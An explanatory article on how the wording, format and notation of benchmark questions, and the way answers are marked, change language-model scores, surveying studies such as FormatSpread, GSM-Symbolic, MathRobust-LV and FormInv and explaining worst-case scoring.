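# How the wording of benchmark questions changes language-model scores, and what worst-case scoring shows

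## Benchmark scores and the wording of questions

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of problems with known answers. A model's score is the share it answers correctly, and people use these scores to compare models. Most benchmarks word each problem in only one way, but a model that solves a problem in one wording may fail it in another. Researchers have been trying to measure how often this happens and how much it changes scores.

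Here is a short algebra problem in words:

> A woman rides a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back along the same road at 4 miles per hour. The whole trip takes 6 hours. How many miles from town did she get?

The same problem as an equation:

> Solve for x: x/20 + x/4 = 6

And as a table, with the request to find x:

| Leg | Speed (miles per hour) | Distance (miles) | Time (hours) |
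|---|---|---|---|
| Out, by bus | 20 | x | ? |
| Back, on foot | 4 | x | ? |
| Whole trip | | | 6 |

The answer is 20 in all three cases, with one hour out on the bus and five hours back on foot. A language model may still solve the story and the equation but get the table wrong. The problem and its one correct answer together are called an *item*, and each of the three presentations is a *rendering* of that item.

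The bus trip is a variation on a problem in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (Nath, Graf and colleagues, 2026), which took it from a 1981 study of algebra story problems. The paper tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on such problems written as stories, as equations and as equations spelled out in words ("Starting with some number, if I multiply it by..."). The models had to give the final answer with no working. They often got one form of a problem right and another wrong, yet average accuracy differed only modestly between forms.

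Both findings can hold at once, because answers that change from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel in an average. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 items when they are written as stories and 80 when they are written as equations. If it solves ten items only as stories and another ten only as equations, its two averages are equal, but it solves only 70 items in both forms.

### From an item to a score

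To produce a score, an evaluator first wraps each item in a *template*, the instruction and layout that stay the same across the whole benchmark. A simple template puts "Question:" before the item and "Answer:" after it. Many templates also include a few solved examples, which researchers call shots, so that a one-shot prompt contains one of them. The model receives the finished prompt and produces an output. An *answer checker* (a matching rule, a program or another model) then marks the output right or wrong, and the score is the average mark over the items:

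$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if the model got item $i$ right and 0 if it did not. A model that solves 750 of 1,000 items scores 75%.

An automatic checker is hard to build because a correct answer can take many forms ("20", "twenty miles", "x = 20"). *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), written by developers of a widely used evaluation library, treats this as a central difficulty of evaluation. The best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which are what the evaluator is trying to test. Multiple-choice benchmarks are popular largely because a fixed list of options makes marking mechanical. Evaluators have therefore long worried about the many ways to word an answer, and the many ways to word a question create the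 same problem on the input side.

MMLU, a standard benchmark of multiple-choice questions, covers 57 subjects of unequal size. Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over questions gives a score several points different from averaging over subjects, so two published scores for the same model can differ even when the questions are worded identically.

### How the model arrives at an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a setting called the *temperature* has sharpened or flattened them. If a token has probability $p_i$ at temperature 1, then at temperature $T$ it has

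$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 1, which is why researchers write "temperature 0" when they mean greedy decoding. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) write in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* that greedy decoding gives one deterministic output per question, while sampling at temperature 1 estimates the performance to expect on average.

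A model that samples can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next with the same prompt, so one right answer to the story and one wrong answer to the table may differ only by chance. Nath and colleagues set the temperature to zero (greedy decoding), so sampling did not cause the flips they saw. But these flips show only that the model's greedy answer changed between two renderings. The model's chance of solving the item may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

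Most current models also write out some reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before the final answer. For the bus problem, it might set up the two travel times, add them and solve for the distance. Each token depends on everything before it, including the question, so a change of wording can change the reasoning and the final answer, just as it can change the answer when there is no chain of thought. *Same Task, Different Statement* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, under greedy decoding. Asked whether a logical argument was valid, the model eliminated one possibility, defaulted to another and wrongly answered "valid". When the premises were restated in symbols, it found the gap in the argument and answered "invalid".

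An evaluator can read the answer off in two ways. On a multiple-choice item there is no need for the model to write anything. The evaluator computes how probable the model finds each option as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as its answer. For an option $a_i$ made up of several tokens, and a prompt $x$, the quantity to compare is

$$\ell_i = \sum_j \log P(a_i^j \mid x, a_i^{<j})$$

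that is, the log-probability of each token of the option given the prompt and the option's earlier tokens, added up. The options may be full answer texts, which the model has not seen in the prompt, or they may be the letters A to D after a prompt that lists the texts.

The alternative is to let the model write freely and have the checker extract the final answer from the text. This method is necessary when the model writes out a chain of thought. In practice, it is also necessary for many commercial models, because the companies that sell access to them often do not disclose the probabilities. The choice of method alone can change a model's score.

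### Template, wording and notation

Presentation can vary at three levels. A template change alters the formatting around the items but not their text, for example by replacing "Question:" with "QUESTION -" or a space with a line break. It applies to every item at once, so it can raise or lower the whole score.

Rewording changes each question separately. For example, a problem can be reworded to begin "After a bus ride out of town at 20 miles per hour, a woman returned on foot" and remain the same problem. Typing errors and stray spaces inside a question are changes of this kind too. Because the changes differ from question to question, some questions may become easier for the model and others harder.

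A change of notation puts the problem into another system of representation, such as the equation and the table used for the bus trip. *TabularMath* (2025) describes a pipeline that partly automates this step by turning word problems into table problems. A language model first extracts the variables and constraints into a formal language, and a solver program checks that they are consistent.

Changing the notation alters what a question tests more than changes at the other levels do. Writing x/20 + x/4 = 6 already does part of the work, because it turns two speeds and a total time into algebra. A model that solves the equation but fails the story version may be good at algebra and bad at setting problems up. That is a real difference in ability, and comparing the versions helped to locate it. A model's failure when a colon is removed doesn't reveal a difference of this kind.

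### Changes that do not count

A rewritten question must have the same correct answer as the original, but this is not enough, because the new wording could give the answer away. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also require that the rewrite keep the information needed to answer. Zhang and colleagues are stricter. Their rewrites must preserve the question's meaning, its goal, all its constraints, and the required type and format of answer, and must reveal nothing about the solution.

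In the bus problem, these conditions rule out removing "along the same road", because the two distances could then differ and the problem would have no single answer. They also rule out adding "the outward leg takes one hour", which leaves the answer at 20 but gives the model a step it was supposed to work out.

Changing the numbers in a question makes a new item, so it does not count as a change in wording, though researchers often discuss the two together. Nath and colleagues included "isomorphic" variants of their problems, which keep the story and change the figures. In one original problem, a man rides out at 20 miles per hour, walks back at 3 and takes six hours; in the variant the figures are 10, 2 and five, so the distance falls from about 15.7 miles to about 8.3. Such variants are a good way to test whether a model has memorised a particular problem, but a model's failure on one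 is no evidence about its sensitivity to wording.

Changing the answer format also does more than reword a question. Biderman and colleagues tested the small open model Mistral-7B on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. It scored 50.1% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of answer texts that the prompt did not list, and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options with letters. The questions were identical, but the second prompt included the alternatives, so the model could rule some out. Relabelling options (A) and (B) as (I) and (II) is a smaller change. Researchers generally accept it as a rendering of the same question because the same option is correct, although the checker expects a different string.

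### FormatSpread

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) drew attention to the subject with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They examined how much accuracy changes when only the template's punctuation, spacing, capitalization and option numbering change. Their tool, FormatSpread, defines the plausible formats for a task and searches them.

The definition is a small grammar. A format consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Another string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, joins the fields. Lists of options also have a numbering style (letters, digits, Roman numerals) and a wrapper such as round or square brackets. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so FormatSpread can change "Passage:" to "PASSAGE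 -" but not to "Text:". Sclar and colleagues filled the grammar with values typical of prompts that people write, and excluded unnatural combinations of separators and line breaks.

For a set of equivalent formats $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ and a dataset $D$, with $m$ the accuracy, they defined the *spread* as

$$\text{spread} = \max_i m(p_i, D) - \min_i m(p_i, D)$$

Computing the spread exactly for one task with 320 formats and 1,000 items would take 320,000 evaluations. FormatSpread reduces this number with a method developed for a gambler who must find the best of many slot machines without wasting coins on the rest. For each format, it maintains a probability distribution over the format's true accuracy. At each step, it draws one value from each distribution, runs the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Promising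 formats therefore get most of the testing. Half the evaluations go to finding the best format this way, and the other half go to finding the worst by choosing the lowest draw instead. With 51,200 evaluations, the search came within one point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats came within four.

Sclar and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), two versions of Falcon-7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across the open models and numbers of examples in the prompt. The spread was far larger on some tasks. On one that asks what kind of stereotype a passage contains, replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%.

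The paper's abstract reports a spread of 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. A wider search in the same paper, over 320 formats, found a spread of 87.6 points for LLaMA-2-70B on its most sensitive task, and 56.2 for GPT-3.5.

These maxima deserve some caution because each is the most extreme of 53 tasks, and a spread can only grow as more formats are tried. Going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least five points on about 17% of tasks. The median spreads in the wider search were 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5, which are still large for changes in punctuation. The two models' results are not directly comparable, however, because Sclar and colleagues ranked the options by probability for LLaMA-2 but had to match the generated text for GPT-3.5.

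The models also date from 2023 or earlier, and apart from LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5 they were small open models. In *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, He, Rungta and colleagues (2024) put the same content into plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML. They found that GPT-4's scores mostly varied less than those of GPT-3.5, whose MMLU score ranged from 50.0% in Markdown to 59.7% in JSON. But one version, GPT-4-32k, fell from 76.2% in plain text to 21.95% in JSON on HumanEval, a set of programming problems.

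Later work shows that part of a large spread in scores can come from marking, because a checker may reject an answer, right or wrong, that is not in the expected form. Marking does not explain the whole effect, since Romanou and colleagues still found that typing errors and misplaced spaces lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025.

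## Making different versions of a question that mean the same

FormatSpread changed only the format of the questions, not their wording. Changing the wording is riskier because even a small edit can change what a question asks. Worst-case scoring also requires many versions of each question, usually more than anyone wants to write by hand, so researchers generate most of them with programs and language models.

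### Edits by rule

The simplest programs add noise to a question. Romanou and colleagues used programs that add typing errors, split or merge words, delete common words, or put five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. This padding doesn't change the question's words, but the other edits can alter or remove a word that the answer depends on. Splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" or "to" can make the relation between two quantities ambiguous. In programming problems, models copied the split words into their code, which then failed to run even when its logic was sound.

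Rules can also change vocabulary and grammar, by swapping a word for a synonym or making an active sentence passive. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, such rules as written instructions with examples. One rule allowed only changes to prepositions, and another allowed only synonyms. The others were to switch the voice, make the style more formal, or use features of African American English. For each sentence and rule, a model returned up to five candidate rewrites, and human annotators judged 4,452 of them.

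The annotators checked whether each candidate followed the rule, kept the meaning and sounded natural. They agreed well on preposition changes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 to 0.92 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but poorly on synonyms, with a kappa of only 0.16 to 0.23. The models had the most difficulty with changes of voice. They restructured sentences without changing the voice, substituted synonyms or dropped content. An automatic filter meant to catch such errors did poorly, and the annotators had accepted only 43% of the voice changes it let through.

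That weakens one of the paper's more striking results. Changing the voice of MMLU's abstract algebra questions cut the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized Google model, by nearly 12%, but some of the reworded questions may have changed in meaning.

### Paraphrase by a language model

An evaluator can also give a language model the whole question and ask it for a new wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five new wordings for nearly all of its 53,966 benchmark questions. The answer options stayed in their original order so that only the wording of the question changed. The model refused to reword 31 questions, typically because of explicit language.

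Having a language model reword questions is easy, but a model that can change any part of a question can make almost any kind of mistake. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) gives examples of language models restating scientific findings with more certainty than the original had, which could change the correct answer to a true-or-false item. People checked the paraphrases for *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) using a list of faults to reject, including a flipped negation, a changed number, a reversed comparison, and a swapped subject and object.

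A paraphrase can also make a question easier without changing its meaning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 43.5% on the original multiple-choice questions in Brittlebench and between 45.3% and 46.7% on three kinds of paraphrase written by GPT-4o. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the paraphrasing model may standardise the language, or that models may do better on text that a model wrote. Paraphrasing does not help every model, since GPT-5 lost between 4.6 and 5.7 points on the same paraphrases. Still, an evaluator who gets every paraphrase from one model may overestimate how robust some models would be on questions that people write.

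### Translation between notations

Translating a problem into another notation, as *TabularMath* does from words into tables, can lose information that was only implicit in the original. Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, started from theorems in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. A Lean theorem specifies what kind of object it is about. One theorem states that, in ordered systems such as the real numbers, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number. An English version left out the restriction to ordered systems and referred only to "a number". The claim is false for complex numbers, since |i|² is 1 and i² is −1, and Claude Sonnet answered "false" for this reason.

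English can add ambiguity too. A theorem about remainders became a question about a number's "modulus", which can also mean its absolute value, and Claude Sonnet again answered "false".

### Symbolic templates and GSM-Symbolic

A *symbolic template* is a question with slots in it (unrelated to the prompt templates described earlier). To make one, a person marks the names and numbers that may change, then specifies the values each can take and the conditions that keep the problem sensible, such as that the answer must be a whole number. A program then fills the slots and computes the new answer.

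Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made 100 such templates from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and generated 50 versions of each. They checked ten versions per template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two of the tested models had answered correctly. Scores varied across the 50 resulting sets, with a gap between the best and worst of more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini, both small open models. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers did.

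But changing the numbers creates a new item, and some versions change the problem further. One question asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes. The answer is $31. A harder version adds another price cut after 25 minutes, which lowers the answer to $24, and a still harder one also adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which lowers it to $18. The harder versions are longer problems, so lower scores on them don't measure the effect of wording.

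Another set, GSM-NoOp, inserts a remark that doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the inserted remark says that five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is still 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65% on this set. Because the answers stay the same, these questions pass the looser test of equivalence that Romanou and colleagues use. But they also require models to work out which information to ignore, which the original questions did not.

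Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) object in *MathRobust-LV* that GSM-Symbolic changes the content and the solution along with the wording, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop in scores. The objection holds for the new numbers and added clauses, but it applies less well to the comparison in which Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only names.

GSM-Symbolic tested models from 2024 or earlier. Kirtane and colleagues ran 21 mostly newer open models on its questions, and 19 scored lower than on the GSM8K test set, by at most 6.7 points. The comparison is loose because the GSM-Symbolic questions are based on only 100 of the 1,319 questions in that test set.

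### MathRobust-LV

Kirtane and colleagues built a test from variants of math problems that change the names, the setting and the letter for the unknown but keep the numbers, the solution steps and the answer. They chose 130 high-school-level problems, half from the MATH benchmark and half from past competitions. Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote two variants of every problem, 520 in all, and the researchers checked them by hand and corrected some.

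Of 34 models, 28 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a very small model, dropped the most, from 75.4% to 63.8%. Claude Opus fell from 75.4% to 72.1%. GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, equivalent to one question in 130, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 0.2 points.

The paper's own showcase example contains a fault that the manual check seems to have missed. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali took on 4x more dogs or if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali, so

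$$\frac{16+4x}{12} = \frac{16+x}{12-x}$$

and x is 5. In the variant, Alice has 16 first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies, and the ratio is that of her first editions to his signed copies. When Bob gives Alice y signed copies, he has fewer, but she has no more first editions than before (unless the signed copies happen to be first editions as well). The equation is then

$$\frac{16+4y}{12} = \frac{16}{12-y}$$

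and y is 8. The answer key still has 5, so a model that reads the question literally gets it wrong.

This fault may have influenced the design of the whole test. Kirtane and colleagues first tried four kinds of variation on a single problem, then scaled up the kind on which the leading models did worst. The appendix prints the dog-walking problem next to those results. If that was the problem they used, the models may have done worst on the chosen kind because the variant was faulty. The printed versions of the original and the other three variations also lack the factor 4, which leaves them with no positive solution, though this could be a misprint.

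### How researchers check equivalence

A program can check some features of a paraphrase exactly. For *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a program accepted a paraphrase of a maths problem only if it contained the same numbers as the original, and otherwise had the paraphrasing model generate another. This check catches a changed number but misses a change from "five more than" to "five less than". The proof assistant Lean can provide a stronger check by proving that two formal statements are equivalent. But the tested models read English, so someone still has to judge whether the English matches the formal statement.

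People notice subtler problems. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives the example of a question that asked which two terms describe weather. One option was "wind direction and amount of erosion", which the paraphrase changed to how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows. Both annotators objected that the question had asked for two terms. But human checking is slow and expensive, and annotators can disagree as badly as Chataigner's did about synonyms.

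A cheaper alternative is to have a model judge the paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the judging model had to decide whether two questions were interchangeable, with no constraint added or removed. But different judges find different numbers of faults. In *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026), GPT-4.1 rejected 2.4% of 250 paraphrases of social media profiles, while Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 8.0% of the same paraphrases. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also reports that judging models give inconsistent verdicts when someone rewords their instructions.

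### Why a few faults matter more for a worst-case score

Suppose that each rendering has a probability q of being faulty, independently of the others, and that every item has K renderings. The expected share of items with at least one faulty rendering is

$$1-(1-q)^K$$

If each rendering has a 2% chance of being faulty (q = 2%), the chance that a question with ten renderings has at least one faulty one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A model that solves every sound rendering and fails every faulty one would then have an average accuracy of 98% but a worst-rendering score of about 82%. Adding more renderings lowers the worst-rendering score further but doesn't change the average.

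The result depends heavily on q, which is hard to know. If benchmark paraphrases were faulty at the rate GPT-4.1 found when judging profiles, 22% of items would have at least one faulty version among ten. At the rate Gemini found, 57% would. In Brittlebench, a judging model found five faults in 2,400 noisy questions, and at that rate about 2% of items would be affected.

The formula overstates the damage if faults cluster on items that are hard to reword, because fewer items are then affected. A faulty rendering that gives the answer away raises a model's average score, but it doesn't change the worst-rendering score as long as some other rendering is harder. Faults therefore affect the worst-rendering score mainly when they make a question harder or its answer key wrong.

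### FormInv

FormInv shows how much rewording can affect results and how much of that effect can come from bad rewordings. Thomas and Thomas took 103 theorems from Mathlib, Lean's library of verified mathematics, and had GPT-4o reword each in up to eight ways, which made 760 versions including the originals. A computer algebra program checked some of these, and an expert read all those that rephrased definitions or mathematical vocabulary. The models had to answer TRUE or FALSE.

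The study covered nine models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The failure rates below are averages for four of them (Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3) on the first 50 theorems.

| Family of rewording | Example or description | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Connective | "if and only if" becomes "exactly when" | 22.2% |
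| Unpacked definition | "prime" becomes "has exactly two positive divisors" | 8.7% |
| Order of comparison | √x ≥ 0 becomes 0 ≤ √x | 8.3% |
| Domain equivalent | the same claim in another mathematical vocabulary | 7.3% |
| Surface syntax | synonyms and small changes of phrasing | 5.3% |
| Active and passive | "n divides 0" becomes "0 is divisible by n" | 5.2% |
| Quantifier | "every number" becomes "for any number n" | 4.0% |
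| Formal notation | n mod n becomes n % n | 4.0% |

Thomas and Thomas stress that models have opposite weaknesses. Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the reordered comparisons and GPT-4o failed none, while GPT-4o did worse on unpacked definitions. The evidence is thin. The two smallest families have 24 and 26 renderings, so one answer changes a rate by about four points, and Claude failed only 8.3% of comparisons on the full 103 theorems. In one failure, Claude accepted that √x ≥ 0 for every real x and then rejected 0 ≤ √x. These answers are inconsistent, but the rejection is defensible in ordinary mathematics, where negative numbers have no real square root, whereas Lean sets those roots to zero.

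The all-correct rate ranged from 82% for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o to 50% for Claude Haiku, whose accuracy over all versions was still 86%. Much of this gap arises because a model that makes more errors will get every version right less often. To remove this effect, Thomas and Thomas looked at the 43 theorems that every model answered correctly in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 answered at least one sound rewording incorrectly for 4.7% of these theorems, and Claude Haiku did so for 41.9%. When they sampled each answer eight times, nearly all of Haiku's changes from right to wrong proved systematic. Most of the models in between were too close together to rank.

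On 100 harder theorems the families no longer differed much, and all eight had failure rates between 28% and 35%.

The audit covered the connective family, which looked by far the hardest. Many theorems hold in only one direction. For example, if a number divides both m and n, it divides their sum. GPT-4o reworded this to claim that a number divides the sum "exactly when" it divides each part. That is false, because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that answered FALSE were right but were scored as wrong. Two annotators checked 15 connective rewordings and found that 7 overstated the theorem in this way. Removing those cut the family's failure rate from 22.2% to about 11%. The lower figure is rough because no whole number of failures out of 15 gives 22.2%, so that rate must come from a different selection of rewordings than the audit.

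Thomas and Thomas also propose an automatic audit that flags a rewording if at least six of the nine models fail it after passing the original. It caught all seven overreaching connectives. In a separate test with planted errors, it caught all eight that changed the correct answer and missed one that did not. The audit costs less than $10 to run, but it cannot distinguish a broken rewording from a fair one that most models fail. Deleting the fair ones would make models look more robust than they are.

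This ambiguity affects the paper's most prominent result. Using a panel of four models, the audit flagged 4 of 129 paraphrases in MathCheck, a published benchmark, and removing them dropped GPT-4o from second place to fourth. GPT-4o had given the expected answer to three of the four. Thomas and Thomas conclude that broken questions had inflated its score, but it may have read difficult questions better than the other models did. In the fourth case, the paraphrase changed 0.5 hours a day to 30 minutes and all four models failed to convert the units, which could be the models' mistake. Reading some of the paraphrases by hand revealed a clearer fault, in which "four times as old as" had become "four times more than", which strictly means five times. The automatic audit missed it because the models still gave the expected answer.

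## Score changes caused by how answers are marked

A new template can lead a model to phrase its answers differently, and an answer checker that accepted the old phrasing may reject the new one. An evaluator who sees only the scores would conclude that the model is sensitive to wording, even if it solves the same problems as before.

### How a checker rejects a correct answer

Comparing the probabilities of the labels A to D on a multiple-choice item works if the model is about to write a label. But some templates ask for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B", so the most likely next token is "I". The label with the highest probability at that point may not be the option the model would go on to name. A similar problem occurs when a template numbers the options 1 to 4 but the evaluator still compares the probabilities of the letters.

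*My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent the written answers of models trained to follow instructions, and that they depend more on the prompt's format than the written answers do. The size of the error differs between models. In *Look at the Text* (2024), Gemma-7B scored 30.2% on MMLU by first-token probability and 50.8% by its written answers, while Mistral-7B scored about 53% either way. Marking the written answers therefore reduced Gemma's gap to Mistral from 23 points to 3.

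To mark a written answer, an evaluator first has to find it in the model's response, usually with a search pattern that takes whatever follows a phrase like "Final answer:". If the model ends with "So I would choose B", the search finds nothing, and some checkers then fall back on a guess. For example, the marking code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, takes the last standalone capital letter from A to J (*ABCD*, 2026), which could be the pronoun "I".

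Finding the answer is not enough either, because the checker still has to match it to the answer key. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, give an example from Falcon-3 7B, a small open model. A triangle has sides AB = 6, BC = 8 and CA = 10, and the line that bisects the angle at A meets BC at D. The model had to find AD² and conclude with "Final answer: X". It worked through the problem correctly and ended with this line:

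```
Final answer: \( \boxed{45} \)
```

The model correctly answered 45, but it wrapped the number in LaTeX commands that draw a box around it. The search found the phrase and took everything after it, including these commands. The checker failed to match this text to the "45" in the key and marked the answer wrong. A checker that extracted the number from the box would have marked it right. So a template that led the model to write a bare number could raise its score even if the model got no better at geometry.

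Answers in words are harder still. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, the usual checker counts the words that the answer shares with the reference. If P is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, the mark is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "50 years", "Fifty years" has P = R = 1/2 and gets a mark of 0.5, although it is correct. "He waited fifty years" gets 0.33, because P falls to 1/4. A template that encourages full sentences will therefore lower the score. Translating a question can have a similar effect. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a checker for maths problems in several languages that treats every full stop as a decimal point, so it would read the German "1.000", which means one thousand, as 1.

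Marking errors can be very large. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks and compared rule-based marks with those of a judging model, which agreed with human markers on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. On MATH, the rules found no answer in 92% of Llama-3 70B's outputs and understated its accuracy by 73 points. Qwen-3 32B usually followed the requested format on multiple-choice questions, but strict matching still lowered its score by 23 points, and it fell about 18 places in the ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, found a model that scored 0.3% when its whole answer had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

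Those are extreme cases. *ABCD* reports that the main search patterns found about 98% of most models' answers on MMLU-Pro, although the first pattern found only 70–80% for two DeepSeek models. Marking can also inflate a model's score. One benchmark in the cybersecurity audit excludes unreadable answers from the count, so they don't lower the score.

### Rules compared with a judging model

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported sensitivity to templates comes from marking. They tested four small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, using greedy decoding and 12 templates for each benchmark. GPT-4o helped write the templates, which varied the instructions, the labels of the options and the requested form of the answer. Some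 were fanciful, such as one for NarrativeQA that asked for "a shard of truth" and another that imitated a game show.

Hua and colleagues marked the answers with conventional rules and again with a judging model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The judge was given the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and decided whether the output matched the reference. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method compared option probabilities, which was possible only for the four open models.

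On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the ARC science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when scored by option probabilities. Guessing among four options also gives 25%, which suggests that the probabilities barely reflected the model's answers under the worst template. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points with this method and 0.5 points with the judge.

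Hua and colleagues also checked whether templates change the ranking of models. For each pair of templates they computed Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where K is the number of models and $d_k$ is the difference between model k's ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

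| Benchmark | Models compared | Rules | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | all 7 | none available | 0.81 |

(The paper's text gives 0.40 rather than 0.59 for NarrativeQA under the rules.)

The judge made rankings more stable on every benchmark where they had been unstable under the rules. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the correlation for the four open models was still 0.50, so which of them came out ahead often depended on the template. The paper's main figure for that benchmark, 0.90, covers all seven models. Adding three stronger models raises the correlation if they rarely change places with the weaker ones, even when the order of the weaker ones is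 no more stable.

The multiple-choice results also don't show that an evaluator needs a judging model. Hua and colleagues compared option probabilities marked by rule with written answers marked by a judging model, so they changed both the answer format and the marking method. Most of the improvement might have come from letting the models write. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that the average score on ARC-Challenge rose from 46.3% with option probabilities to about 75% with written answers. The success of simple search patterns in *ABCD* suggests that rules could have marked many such answers correctly.

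MATH is the cleanest comparison, because the models wrote out their answers under both methods. The rules simplified each expression and tested whether it was mathematically equivalent to the reference, so 1/2 and 0.5 would count as the same answer. Accuracy and rankings were about as stable with these rules as with the judge. But when Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also used an equivalence tool on MATH, it was right only 73% of the time. Unlike Hua and colleagues, they gave the models no solved examples, which probably would have shown the models how to present an answer. A checker can also be stable but inaccurate if it rejects about the same share of correct answers under every template.

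The artefact also affected an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 2023. Its scores had a standard deviation across templates of 0.14 when marked by the rules and 0.02 when marked by the judge. Some of the large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found for LLaMA-2 by ranking options may have had the same cause.

### Steady averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artefact of marking. This is reasonable for average scores, but their human annotations show that individual answers were less stable. Three students marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88% on SimpleQA, 68% on MATH and 52% on GPQA Diamond, where Gemma-2 got the other 24 questions right with some templates and wrong with others.

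The 73%, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence that templates hardly matter, includes questions that a model got wrong every time, so it is not the share of questions answered correctly every time. It can fall but not rise as an evaluator tries more templates. By contrast, the paper reports much the same variation in average scores on ARC-Challenge with over 100 templates as with 12.

A simple calculation shows how both results can hold. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them the model's success under each template is an independent coin flip. The standard deviation of its accuracy across templates is then

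$$\frac{\sqrt{140 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}}{1000} \approx 0.006$$

This is close to what Hua and colleagues measured for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where answers to 14% of the annotated questions changed between right and wrong. The low standard deviation therefore doesn't show that those answers were stable.

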